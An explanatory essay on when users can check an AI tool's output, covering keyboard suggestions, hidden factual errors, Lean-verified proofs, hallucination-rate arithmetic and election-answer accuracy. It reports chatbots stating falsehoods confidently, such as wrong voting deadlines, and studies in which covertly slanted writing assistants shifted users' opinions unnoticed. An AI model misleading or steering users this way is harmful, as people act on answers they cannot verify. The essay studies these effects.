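# When users can check an AI tool's output and when they cannot

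## Why a wrong word suggestion shows and a wrong answer may not

Checking an AI tool's output means using something other than the output itself to find out whether it is correct. How well users can do this depends on the tool and on what they already know. People typing on a phone see at once when the keyboard suggests the wrong word, because they know which word they meant. But someone who asks an AI assistant such as ChatGPT when a treaty took effect usually doesn't know the date, and can't tell from the answer alone whether it is right.

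The wrong word is a visible error, one the user notices from the output itself with almost no effort. The wrong date is a hidden error, which looks to the user like a correct output. Whether an error is visible or hidden depends on the user as well as the mistake. A historian who knows the treaty would spot the wrong date immediately, and a learner of English may miss the wrong word. The difference matters because people act on what they read. Reliance is acting on an output or adopting it as one's own answer. Trust is an attitude, and a person can have one without the other, as when someone short of time uses a translation they half doubt. Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right.

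### How a typist uses a suggestion

Phone keyboards suggest words using a language model, a program that estimates which words are likely to follow the text so far. The keyboard shows two or three suggestions in a bar above the keys and updates them as the user types. Suppose the user wants "return" and has typed "re". If the bar shows "return", they can tap it. If it shows "really" and "result", they can type another letter and look again, or finish the word by hand. "Really" may be an excellent guess from two letters, but it is wrong because the user meant a different word. Users know which word they meant, so they need no expertise to reject the suggestion.

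Li and Feit (2026), in *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry*, turned this routine into a computer model. At each step their simulated typist chooses where to look (the keys, the text field or the suggestion list) and what to do with the finger (type the next letter, delete, pick a suggestion or wait). It learns by trial and error from a reward that arrives at the end of each word. With the symbols shortened, the reward is

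R = (1 − E^β) − γ × (T / L) + P × I

E is the error rate in the finished word, which the program computes by comparing the typed text with the target word. T is the time taken, and L is the length of the word. I is 1 if the typist picked a suggestion and 0 otherwise, and P is how much the typist likes to rely on the keyboard. The weights β and γ set how heavily errors and slowness count. Accuracy raises the reward, and time per letter lowers it. Picking a suggestion adds to the reward even when it saves no time, because people in earlier studies used suggestions that did not make them faster.

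The simulated typist can tell whether the target word is in the list by looking at it, which is a fair assumption about typing. One could write much the same reward for a person who asks an assistant a question, since a correct answer exists and a mistake has consequences. But one could no longer assume that looking is enough to tell, because the asker can read the whole answer without learning whether it is right.

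Typists don't always know enough to check a suggestion. People who are unsure of a spelling rely on the suggestion list for it, so Li and Feit's simulated typist stops misspelling a word once it has seen that word in the list. *On Suggesting Phrases vs. Predicting Words for Mobile Text Composition* (Arnold, Gajos and Kalai, 2016) found that suggesting whole phrases can also shape what people write.

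### What a look costs

Checking an AI tool's output takes time, money and skill. Checking a word suggestion takes little of these, but it does take some, and researchers have measured how much in several ways. Quinn and Zhai (2016), in *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, had people copy text with a keyboard that showed suggestions always, never, or only when a suggestion's probability passed a threshold. The more readily suggestions appeared, the fewer keyboard actions people needed and the better they liked the keyboard. But people also took longer on average, because attending to the suggestions and using them took more time than the reduced typing saved.

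Most estimates of the time it takes to look at a suggestion and select it are under a second. Per Ola Kristensson, in *Do you use predictive text*, puts it at 0.45 seconds, compared with 0.26 seconds to hit a key. At those speeds, a suggestion has to replace at least two keystrokes to save time, and looking without finding the right word wastes time. He and a colleague simulated typists with different habits and found that suggestions helped most when typists looked at them only for words of six letters or more, and only after typing three letters. Even then, typists gained only two words a minute, while bad habits slowed them by up to eight words a minute.

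Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze (2020), in *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed*, recorded a longer pause. They recruited 170 people online to copy 30 short phrases each on their own Android phones, and analyzed data from the 150 who followed the instructions. The right word appeared in the suggestion bar 94% of the time, yet participants paused for an average of 0.97 seconds between their last keystroke and picking a suggestion. Words entered with a suggestion took 7.07 seconds in all, compared with 4.98 seconds for the average word. Part of that difference is probably because people tended to use suggestions for longer words.

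The largest data set calls for similar caution. Kristensson and his colleagues collected typing from more than 37,000 volunteers in 2019, and those who used predictive text typed 33 words a minute, compared with 35 for those with no aid. But the volunteers chose their own aids, and slow typists are more likely to choose suggestions, so we cannot conclude from these figures that suggestions slowed anyone down. Controlled experiments are better evidence, and they also found slower typing with suggestions. *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption* (Roy, Berlioux and colleagues, 2021) compared people's speed with and without suggestions and found that suggestions slowed typing in nearly every case. The exceptions were slow typists who had very accurate suggestions.

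Users spend much of the lost time looking at suggestions without picking one. *How We Type with Word Suggestions* (Li and Feit, 2025) tracked the eyes of people typing on their own phones and found that they picked nothing 68% of the time they consulted the list. The keyboard's suggestions were at fault in only about half of these failures. In 43.6% of cases, people typed the word by hand after looking at the correct suggestion. This is the mildest form of underreliance, since it only adds a few keystrokes.

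Users rarely insert wrong words from the suggestion bar. Alharbi and colleagues counted 2,956 picks, and participants went back to change or extend the picked word only 48 times. Autocorrection, which replaces a typed word without asking, made 1,238 replacements, of which 7% were wrong. Fixing a wrong one took 5.5 seconds on average. Participants immediately undid 30% of the wrong replacements and left 36% in place, either because they did not notice or because they did not care. They were copying someone else's phrases for a dollar, so they had little reason to care. Even users who know the right word have to look at the output to see an error. They must look at a suggestion to pick it, but autocorrection can change a word without their looking.

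### How typists learn what the keyboard is worth

Typists also learn something about the keyboard each time they look at the suggestion bar. Feedback is information that arrives after an output and shows whether it was correct. Typists get it almost immediately, because they can compare each suggestion with the word they intended. A few minutes of typing can supply dozens of observations, and typists notice the wrong suggestions as reliably as the right ones.

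Roy and colleagues tested how well people use this information. They defined the accuracy of suggestions for a phrase as the share of its keystrokes that a perfect user could save. If a phrase takes 34 keystrokes and the suggestions could save 17 of them, their accuracy is 0.5. The researchers gave 36 people suggestions with an accuracy of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, twelve people at each level, and had them copy 20 phrases on each of three devices. People rated the suggestions higher at each step up in accuracy. They also used them more, from fewer than half a suggestion per phrase at the lowest level to more than three on phones and tablets at the highest. They took only about 15% of the possible savings at the two lower levels, but up to 70% on the phone at the highest level.

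Trust is calibrated when it matches how often a tool is right on a given kind of task, and these participants came close to that on average within a one-hour session. It is less clear that typists know when a particular look at the suggestions will help. Li and Feit's eye-tracking participants used suggestions every day, yet they still timed their looks poorly for what the keyboard could deliver. In the later simulation, accuracy meant the chance that the right word appears before the typist has finished it. Higher accuracy led to more use of suggestions but also to more looks that ended without a pick, and 60–70% gave the best trade-off. The results are compatible if people learn roughly how good the keyboard is without learning which words it is good at. They waste glances as a result, but the comparison still stops nearly all wrong words at the last step.

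### When the user does not have the answer

A wrong word suggestion can be easier to notice than a wrong answer, even when the same language model produces both. *MindChat* (2025) describes a spelling system for brain–computer interfaces, which let people enter text through their brain signals. Its suggestions come from GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI also used in ChatGPT. When the user has spelled "tell a j", the system offers "joke", "jingle", "journey", "jigsaw" and "jargon". Someone who wants to tell a joke can easily reject the other four, because they already know which word they want. If they ask the same model who first told the joke, it again produces likely text, but they need another source to check it, such as a book, a database or another person's memory.

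In ChatGPT use, 49% of messages seek information or advice, while 40% ask the model to carry out a task, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research. Some requests for information or advice have no single right answer, and people sometimes half know the answer already. In the other cases, users can't check a reply the way a typist checks a suggested word, by comparing it with what they already had in mind.

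The linguist Gabriel Doyle gives a detailed example in *AI and Lies* (2023). He was listening to *Hardcore Will Never Die, But You Will*, a 2011 album by the band Mogwai, and wondered which city the cover showed. A web search led him to Quora, a site where members answer one another's questions. Years earlier, two people had answered that it was New York, and one had linked to a street-level view from the George Washington Bridge that matched the picture. Quora had placed an answer generated with ChatGPT above both of these, and it said the city was Glasgow.

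The human answers were right, but Doyle asked the chatbot for more anyway. The reply first described Mogwai as a Scottish band who formed in Glasgow in 1995, which Doyle knew the band well enough to recognize as true. It then identified the scene on the album cover as the motorway junction at Charing Cross in Glasgow. That junction exists, as anyone can quickly confirm, but it is not on the cover. The statements Doyle could check against his own knowledge or easily look up were correct, while the one he had asked for was false, and nothing in the wording distinguished it from the others.

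Doyle argues that the accurate opening made matters worse because it built up trust just before he had to depend on it. His argument is persuasive up to a point. A true sentence about the band's origins is some evidence that the source knows about the band, but it is evidence about widely known facts, which people rarely need to ask about. Glasgow was also a plausible guess for a Glaswegian band, so the error fitted everything else on the screen. Doyle suggests that a keen player of geography-guessing games would have found the city more American than Scottish. The error would have been visible to that person, or nearly so.

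Checking the answer took Doyle a minute or two with online maps, roughly a hundred times as long as a glance at a suggestion bar. He could see that the cover did not match Charing Cross, but he could not rule out every other view in Glasgow. The matching view of New York, which he found through the human answers, convinced him. He also doubts that anyone would check without a reason to be suspicious. A reader who stopped at the first answer would have had no such reason and, most likely, no later feedback. Searching again might not have helped, because Google had begun to show the Glasgow answer as its extract from the Quora page.

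This single anecdote about a 2023 chatbot cannot show how often assistants are wrong, but it does show why a user's impression of an assistant is harder to correct than a typist's impression of a keyboard. It also shows that calibrated trust is not enough, because someone might know that an assistant is right nine times in ten on a certain kind of question and still have no idea which answers are wrong. Users also need discrimination, which means accepting right outputs more often than wrong ones. A typist can do this by comparing the suggested word with the intended one, but someone asking a question needs another way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

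### An early statement of the problem

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described this problem in December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT was released. They asked it some basic questions about information security and found that most of its answers sounded plausible but were false. They thought the danger was that users could not recognize a wrong answer unless they already knew the right one. They pointed to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer questions, which had received thousands of incorrect answers written with ChatGPT. These answers read like good ones, so experts had to vet them before anyone could remove them, and the site banned ChatGPT-written answers within a week.

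Narayanan and Kapoor did not conclude that the models were useless. They listed three kinds of task for which the tools could already be very helpful:

- tasks where the user can easily check the output, such as finding a bug in a program
- tasks where truth is beside the point, such as writing fiction
- tasks where part of the model's training data acts as a source of truth, such as translation

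Debugging is similar to the typist's case. A programmer may not know where the bug is, but once the model points to a line, it is generally easy to see whether the diagnosis is right. Narayanan and Kapoor were more doubtful about having the model write new code, since testing it thoroughly might take longer than writing it. They cited a study in which the coding assistant GitHub Copilot produced insecure code 40% of the time. Fiction doesn't have to be factually correct, and a writer can tell whether they dislike a paragraph by reading it.

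Translation belongs on the list for another reason. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the models to do it well because the web contains many texts in more than one language. That makes errors less common but no easier to see. A reader who cannot read the original is in the same position as Doyle with his album cover. The list therefore includes both tasks in which the user can catch an error and tasks in which there should be few errors. Only debugging clearly gives the user a way to test a factual claim.

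People now use chatbots more widely than Narayanan and Kapoor expected in 2022. They suspected that the legitimate applications would stay fairly narrow unless accuracy improved, and they thought it far from obvious that people would soon use chatbots in everyday life to learn, to replace search, or for conversation. Accuracy has improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, based on a study of 1.5 million conversations, reports 700 million weekly users less than three years after they wrote. About one message in ten involved tutoring. Information seeking grew from 14% to 24% of use in a year, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Much of that growth lies outside the three kinds of task on the 2022 list, in questions where the truth of the answer matters and the user can't quickly check it.

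## Telling in advance whether an error would show

Narayanan and Kapoor sorted uses of ChatGPT by the kind of task, but whether an error shows also depends on the user. A more reliable way of sorting starts from what the user knows and can do. Before reading an answer, a user can ask four questions, in this order:

1. **Do I already hold the standard?** Someone who knows which word or meaning they want can compare the output with it.
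2. **Would I recognize the right answer on seeing it?** A word on the tip of the tongue is like this. The person can't produce it but knows it when it appears.
3. **Is there a test I can run?** A test is a procedure whose result the user can read without knowing the answer beforehand, such as trying a formula on figures they have already added up by hand.
4. **Will events show me the truth, in time and traceably?** "In time" means before the damage is done. "Traceably" means that the user will be able to connect what happened with the answer they relied on.

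If users have the standard for judging an answer, or would recognize the right answer, they will see an error. If they only have a test, the error stays hidden until they run it, and whether that is worth the trouble depends on the stakes. If only later events can reveal the error, they will have relied on the answer before they find out. If they have none of these, the error will stay hidden unless they ask someone who knows, such as a pharmacist.

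The table sorts ten ordinary requests from someone with no special training.

| Request | What would reveal an error | What could slip through |
|---|---|---|
| The next word of a text message | The user knows the word | Very little, if they look |
| A politer version of their own email | The user knows what they meant | How it strikes the recipient |
| The title of a half-remembered film | The user would recognize it | A similar title that feels right |
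| A spreadsheet formula for overtime pay | A test on a few rows worked out by hand | Cases missing from the test, such as a shift that runs past midnight |
| A restaurant for tonight | Dinner | A better place around the corner |
| A summary of a long report | Comparing its sentences with the report | Whatever the summary leaves out |
| A remedy for a cold | Nothing reliable, since most colds clear up anyway | A useless remedy |
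| A message in a language they can't read | Nothing, unless the recipient complains | A wrong meaning, or rudeness |
| Whether two drugs are safe together | Nothing before they take them, and side effects can look like illness | A dangerous combination |
| The deadline for appealing a court ruling | The court's refusal, after the date has passed | The loss of the right to appeal |

A pharmacist or a lawyer would fill in some of the rows differently. Even where a test exists, running it can be a nuisance. In a study by Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), *It's like a rubber duck that talks back*, 15 people analyzed data with Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, and verifying the results was one of their main frustrations.

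### Recognizing an answer one could not give

It may seem odd that anyone can recognize an answer they don't know. The classic version of this puzzle is in Plato's *Meno*, from the fourth century BC. Meno asks Socrates how a person can look for something without knowing what it is, and how, even if they stumbled on it, they would know it was what they were looking for.

Socrates replies with a geometry lesson. He draws a square with two-foot sides and an area of four square feet, then asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry for the side of a square with twice the area. The boy suggests four feet, which gives an area of sixteen instead of eight, and then three feet, which gives nine. Each time, he sees his mistake once he works out the area. Socrates then draws the diagonal of the original square, and under questioning the boy agrees that a square built on it has an area of eight.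 Socrates takes this as evidence that the boy was remembering what his soul had known before birth. A simpler explanation is that the boy knew the area had to be eight and could count.

Meno's puzzle is therefore a difficulty only for people who don't know any condition that the right answer must meet. Doyle, who wanted to know which city was on an album cover, could compare the cover with a street view. People with a word on the tip of their tongue often have something to check against too. When Roger Brown and David McNeill read out definitions of rare words for *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (1966), students who felt close to a word could often give its first letter or its number of syllables. Someone who asks whether two drugs interact usually has nothing to check the answer against, because "yes" and "no" fit equally well with everything they know.

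The feeling of recognition can also mislead. *An Autoethnographic Case Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Utility for Accessibility* (Glazko, Yamagami and colleagues, 2023) describes how seven researchers, some of them disabled, used AI tools over three months. They kept notes on their own use and presented them through invented characters. "Sam", who is autistic and worries about sounding anxious at work, had GPT-4 rewrite messages to be confident and concise. The results read the way Sam wished the originals had, but trusted colleagues often preferred the originals and found the new versions robotic. Sam was better able to judge ChatGPT's translation of a holiday greeting to relatives abroad. Sam could not write their language but could read it well enough to see that the translation was friendly and not too formal.

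Later in the *Meno*, Socrates says that a guide with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get travelers there as well as a guide who knows the road. He adds that true opinions tend to run away until people tie them down by working out why they are true. Similarly, a correct answer that the user can't check works well until another source contradicts it, and then the user has no reason to keep it.

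### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. A simple way to find them is to divide 8,051 by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first 22 primes all leave a remainder, and the next, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. But if an assistant supplies 83 and 97, the person can check the answer with one multiplication, however the assistant found it. A hundred 83s are 8,300, and subtracting three 83s (249) leaves 8,051.

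Carl Pomerance, who became an expert on factoring, was asked to factor 8,051 in a school contest with a five-minute limit. He recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996) that he spent too long looking for a clever shortcut and then ran out of time to test possible divisors. There was a shortcut, since 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Finding the factors may therefore take seconds or many minutes, depending on the person, while checking them takes everyone about the same time.

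This advantage disappears when the answer is that something does not exist. The number 8,053 has no such factors, so an assistant that correctly reports this gives the user nothing to multiply. Checking the claim by the plain method takes 24 divisions, the same number needed to find the answer in the first place. Many everyday answers have this form, such as "these drugs don't interact," "the contract contains no penalty clause," and "nothing else is due before Friday." No single observation can confirm such an answer, although one counterexample would refute it.

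Checking can even be harder than doing the work. Glazko and colleagues describe "Mia", whose chronic illness causes brain fog and who had GPT-4 and Bing turn web pages into formatted references. The tools made mistakes, but checking a finished reference was much easier for her than building one. She did not use AI to draft her own prose because correcting it to sound like her took longer than writing it herself. The researchers found the tools least useful when checking the output required the same ability the tool was meant to substitute for. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) similarly argues that explanations help mainly when they make an answer easier to verify.

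### A proof that nobody can read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Reading one line a second without a break would take more than six months. Even Alpöge had not mastered all the mathematics around his argument when he released it, as he acknowledged in a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

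A computer can check such a proof because each step is very small and must follow from the axioms and earlier steps by a fixed rule. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how a small part of Lean, the kernel, does the checking. The checking takes no insight into why the proof works. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

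The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day after its release. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers had accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), a Chinese news report, reprints the communities' joint statement.

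People still have to make sure that the theorem in the code is the one they care about. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. He writes a short piece of Lean that looks like Fermat's last theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. But Buzzard's version is false because it covers all of what Lean calls natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

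In that case Lean would at least reject any attempted proof. Adding a condition that no number can meet is more dangerous. The theorem is then true only because it applies to nothing, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for people who think they have proved something, warns that a user can easily write a complicated statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" when it is not the Riemann hypothesis. An expert who knows both Lean and the mathematics has to compare the statement with the claim.

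Some formal statements take much more work to vet than others. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, its statement fits on one line and was already in Mathlib, and Alpöge had not written it himself. Experts had vetted the statement, and volunteers used two separate programs to confirm that his code proved exactly that statement. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that the company Axiom has formalized, is much harder to vet. Its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

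Readers can also be wrong about what a certificate covers. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports on Xena that in around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture. A month earlier, the company had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the paper with its Lean code and found that they did not correspond. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI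 says its models may have produced two different proofs. Lean checks only the proof in the code, so anyone studying the one in the paper still has to check it.

### Showing other people that an answer is right

Alpöge had to convince other mathematicians as well as himself. *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks* (Laughlin and Ellis, 1986) gives four conditions for convincing a group that an answer is correct. The group must share a system of ideas, such as algebra, and have enough information to settle the question within it. Members who did not find the answer must know the system well enough to recognize a correct solution. The member who found it must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it. When groups worked on mathematical problems, one member with the right answer was generally enough to convince the rest. On problems whose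 answers are harder to demonstrate, a correct member tends to need another member's support.

No mathematician could have recognized the Riemann proof as correct by reading it, but many could run a checker and read the one-line statement. Most answers from an assistant have no such mechanical check. Suppose an assistant correctly tells one of two business partners that they can deduct a certain expense from their taxes. If neither partner knows tax law, the one who asked can't show the other that the answer is right, even by repeating the assistant's reasoning word for word, because the other can't tell good tax reasoning from bad.

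### When only events can show the error

Economists have studied the same problem in shopping. Phillip Nelson (1970), in *Information and Consumer Behavior*, distinguished qualities that buyers can inspect before they pay, such as the style of a dress, from those they discover only in use, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna. Later economists called products of these types search goods and experience goods. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which buyers can't judge even after normal use. Their example was the removal of an appendix, which is worth having only if the organ is diseased. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not it was.

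A user can judge a suggested word before using it, as a shopper can judge a dress by trying it on. A restaurant recommendation is like a can of tuna, which the buyer has to taste to judge. A cold remedy is harder to judge because the patient recovers whether or not it works, much like a patient who recovers from an appendix operation whether or not it was needed. Darby and Karni were writing about fraud, in which a surgeon or mechanic profits from recommending unnecessary work. An AI assistant can give a false answer without any such motive, but the user has just as much trouble finding out that it is false.

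The legal deadline fits these categories less well. Like the buyer of an experience good, the user will certainly discover the truth. But Nelson's shopper can buy another brand next week, while someone who has missed the date for an appeal may get no second chance. Darby and Karni saw part of this difficulty, noting that the line between experience and credence blurs when a quality takes a long time to show. That is why events must reveal the truth in time. Traceability also matters, because a bad result can have more than one cause. If a business sends an inquiry in a language its staff can't read and gets no reply, the translation may have been insulting, or the recipient may not have been interested.

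### Outputs that are only partly checkable

A single output can be easy to check in one respect and impossible in another. Glazko and colleagues describe "Jay", a blind software developer who asked GPT-4 for the code of an app screen. He knew the programming language, and the code looked correct to him, but he had no way to verify the layout it produced. He also made a chart with GitHub Copilot, looking up each command in the documentation as he went. A sighted colleague then told him the chart made no sense.

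Programmers who can see the screen have similar trouble noticing security errors. Suppose an assistant writes a login page that pastes whatever visitors type straight into a database command. The page works for every ordinary name, so a programmer who tries it finds nothing wrong. But a visitor who types a piece of database code instead of a name may be able to read everyone's records. The programmer has tested only whether the page lets the right people in. The claim that it keeps the wrong people out is another claim that something does not exist, in this case an input that breaks the page.

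Errors of omission are hard to see for the same reason. A user can compare each sentence in a summary with the original, but to find out what is missing, they have to read the original, which the summary was supposed to spare them. In one such error, the tool ChatPDF oversimplified a paper's argument so much that the paper seemed to recommend consulting caregivers in place of chronically ill people. Mia caught this only because she knew the paper very well. Lists raise the same difficulty. "Jun", a student preparing to teach, gave GPT-4 the code of his slides and asked about accessibility problems. It pointed out several real ones but missed others, including some that its own general advice had covered. He could confirm every problem on the list, but he could not have learned from the list alone that it was incomplete.

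Single-word suggestions seem the safest case, because typists know which word they mean. But when suggestions run to whole sentences, writers may not yet have decided what they want to say. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Independent judges then labeled the opinion in each sentence.

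People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue for the side it was slanted toward, whether that was that social media is good or that it is bad. Haste explains only part of this, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and the effect remained, though smaller, among those who spent four to six minutes on the post. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. These shifts in attitude were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction. Few people noticed the slant, with only 10% of those who agreed with it and 30% of those who disagreed finding the suggestions unbalanced.

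The writer judges these suggestions against an opinion that they are helping to form, which is a problem even if none of them is false and each fits its sentence perfectly. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people as they watched replays of their own writing sessions, and by analyzing logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers often began weighing a suggestion before they had finished thinking of their own ideas, and then built on what it raised. A topic was more likely to appear in the final essay if suggestions had touched on it, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

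One weakness of the 2023 experiment is that the researchers had no record of what people thought beforehand. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with a total of 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, slanted suggestions about standardized testing moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions. In the second, the researchers recorded opinions weeks in advance, on topics such as the death penalty and fracking. People with the slanted assistant moved toward its position, while the control group's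 opinions did not change. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards made a difference.

These assistants were deliberately one-sided, and the researchers measured opinions only in the short term, so the experiments show what suggestions can do but not how much ordinary ones do. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary models that were not told to take a side. In the study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their views on political questions. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced a version of each paragraph, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They made changes only 23% of the time and preferred the AI version in 63% of cases. Yet readers who did not know which version they were seeing rated the writers' views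 as more extreme in the AI versions, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, an effect most writers said they would not want.

Here the writers had a standard to check against, since they had just put their opinion into their own words, but they could not see how strangers would read the new version. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers warned some writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. The warning changed neither how often they edited nor which version they preferred, and Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the risk is unlikely to explain the writers' choices. But a writer cannot tell from a general warning whether a particular paragraph has the problem, or which sentence to change.

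## Deciding whether an answer is worth checking

Whether a particular answer from an AI tool is worth checking depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do and how much work the check would take. Published tests give some idea of how likely a mistake is, but users need to do some arithmetic before they can apply the best-known figure from those tests.

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

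A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" for most of the leading ones. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) describes the quiz behind it. The original version has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering, each with one short answer that only an expert would be likely to know. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in millions of British thermal units per ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect, while a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The models can't search the web and are told to answer only if confident.

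The hallucination rate is then

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers. A rate of 59% therefore means that, of the questions the model failed to get right, it answered 59% wrongly and either declined to answer the rest or gave a partly correct answer. It doesn't mean that 59% of all the model's answers are wrong.

Users need a different figure, the share of the answers they receive that are wrong, and to work it out they also need the model's accuracy. Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right (an invented figure). With a hallucination rate of 59%, it answers 23.6 of the other 40 wrongly. It has then given 83.6 answers, leaving aside partly correct ones, and 28% of them are wrong. With a rate of 4%, it gives only 1.6 wrong answers out of 61.6, or 2.6%. If A is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, the general formula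 is

share of answers that are wrong = (1 − A) × H / (A + (1 − A) × H)

Comparing models by hallucination rate alone can mislead. When Jackson and colleagues ran the quiz in 2025, the rate was 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 26% for Anthropic's small model Claude 4.5 Haiku. But GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and Haiku only 16%. By the formula above, about 56% of GPT-5's answers were wrong, compared with 58% of Haiku's. Haiku declined to answer far more often, but the answers it gave were no more likely to be right.

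A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis had recorded was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that was not among the most accurate. Its users would see few wrong answers because it would decline most of their questions.

### Error rates in autumn 2026

The rates for current models differ widely. Those for Gemini and Command A+ in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which drops the quiz questions that had become too easy. The company reported the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 in October and the one for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The last column applies the invented accuracy of 60% to every model to show the effect of the rates alone.

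| Model | Hallucination rate | Share of answers wrong, if 60% of questions are answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | 25.0% |
| Command A+ (Cohere) | 14% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 2.6% |

For some models, the published scores allow a better estimate. Artificial Analysis also gives each model a net score, the number of right answers per 100 questions minus the number of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have given about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, or about 24% of the answers it gave. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Together with its hallucination rate, that implies about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about 7% of its answers were wrong.

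Claude Fable 5.1 correctly answers nine more questions in every hundred than Gemini 4 Carbon, so users who can easily check each answer would do better with it. Those who can't would probably prefer Gemini 4 Carbon.

These error rates are for expert questions answered without web search, but most people ask easier questions and use assistants that can search the web. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, ran a test closer to everyday use, in which researchers put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date. In 5.9% of the answers, the errors were likely to do harm because they could have led a voter to miss a deadline,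 go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

Claude was asked when the election was in Michigan's 4th congressional district and how to vote. It gave deadlines for registering online and by mail that were later than the real ones. A voter would have had no reason to doubt them, since a deadline in late October is about as plausible as one in the middle of the month.

Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic replied that the nonprofit's researchers had done some of the testing through its developer interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit says it got comparable results from the ordinary website. Microsoft says it has since improved Copilot's election answers.

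Models are much more accurate on questions most people find easy, but they aren't perfectly consistent. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the same five averaged 85.8% when each had to be right every time across repeats and variants.

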